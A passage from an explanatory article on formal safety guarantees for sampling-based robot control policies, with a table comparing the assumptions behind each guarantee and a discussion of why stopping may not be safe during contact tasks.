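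The proof can also reveal dangers that simulation rarely finds. On one path, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, but the computed region overlapped the obstacle, which ruled the path out immediately. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the region can include places the robot never reaches, but the seven collisions confirmed that one was possible here.

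In exchange, the robot gives up much of its ability to react. Nath and colleagues plan a whole path in advance, while a manipulation policy takes a new observation every half second. Verifying one path for a quadcopter in three dimensions took 36 minutes. The researchers tested wheeled robots and quadcopters that avoid contact, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an arm that has to grip a glass.

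### The assumptions behind each guarantee

| Guarantee | Noise draws | Duration | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified chunk | every draw that passes | one chunk | robot and obstacle stay within their error margins |
| Certified chunk with a checked stop | every draw | whole task | exact robot model, fixed obstacles, stopping is safe |
| Library of verified paths | every draw | one path | correct model of the robot's motion, bounded disturbances, verified start region, obstacles as checked |
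| Verified noise boxes | every draw from the boxes | one planned path | one fixed starting condition, robot follows the plan |
| ℓ(1 − β)^N | stated probability | ℓ decisions | share β holds in every state of the set, exact model |
| Conformal margin for rollouts | stated probability | one rollout | new rollout resembles the calibration rollouts, obstacle ignores the robot |
| Set-based training with calibration | stated probability, but the policy draws no noise | fixed recorded states | camera shifts come from the calibrated distribution |

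A guarantee for one action covers a whole task only if the robot always has a safe alternative, already checked, to the next sampled action. An arm moving through free space can simply stop. During contact, stopping may itself cause harm, so the robot would need another safe way to end the task, such as putting down a glass it is holding. Someone would have to specify that ending and check it for every state along the way.

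A guarantee that covers every draw is still only as reliable as its assumptions. If in 1 of 1,000 rollouts the arm strays further from its predicted path than the margin allows, the guarantee can't rule out an accident rate of 1 in 1,000.
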